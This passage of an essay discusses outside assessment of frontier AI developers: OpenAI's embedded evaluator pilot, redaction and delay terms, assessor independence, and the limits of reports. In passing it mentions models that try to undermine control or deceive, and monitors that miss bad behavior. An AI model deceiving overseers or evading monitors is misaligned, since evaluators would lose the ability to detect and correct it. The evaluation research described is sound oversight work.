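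METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could not easily have reached that view.

OpenAI gave more limited access to four organisations in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will examine OpenAI's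 largest training run of a particular type.

OpenAI may ask for publication delays and for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), don't allow a finding to be removed simply for being unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

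OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September to give assessors employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. With employee-level access, assessors who heard about a problem on another project could look into it even if the company had left it out. If they can examine only one training run, they depend on the company having picked the right one.

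Timing can also hide problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. A publication delay has a similar effect if the developer releases or starts using the model in the meantime, because the assessor may report the defeater accurately but too late for anyone to act on it.

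The right to describe what is missing is probably the most valuable part of these agreements. If Apollo reports that OpenAI wouldn't confirm something, readers learn that there is a gap and roughly where it is, just as the engineer learned from the pump's counter that ten infusions were missing. They can then ask how bad the missing evidence could be. If the assessor says that nothing important was removed, readers can put more weight on what remains. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, apart from exceptions it noted.

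Readers still have to trust that the assessor is competent and doesn't need to please the developer. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it access and free use of their models, and it could lose that access by annoying them. Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting company Accenture, is also a business partner, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

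An assessor can describe a gap only if it knows the gap exists. If a developer withholds a damaging test result and the assessor never learns that the test took place, the published report will look complete. A leak, a later incident or another assessor with different access might reveal the omission. But if the developer didn't know about the problem either, for instance because no monitor recorded a model's bad behavior, neither a leak nor another assessor would reveal it before an incident did.
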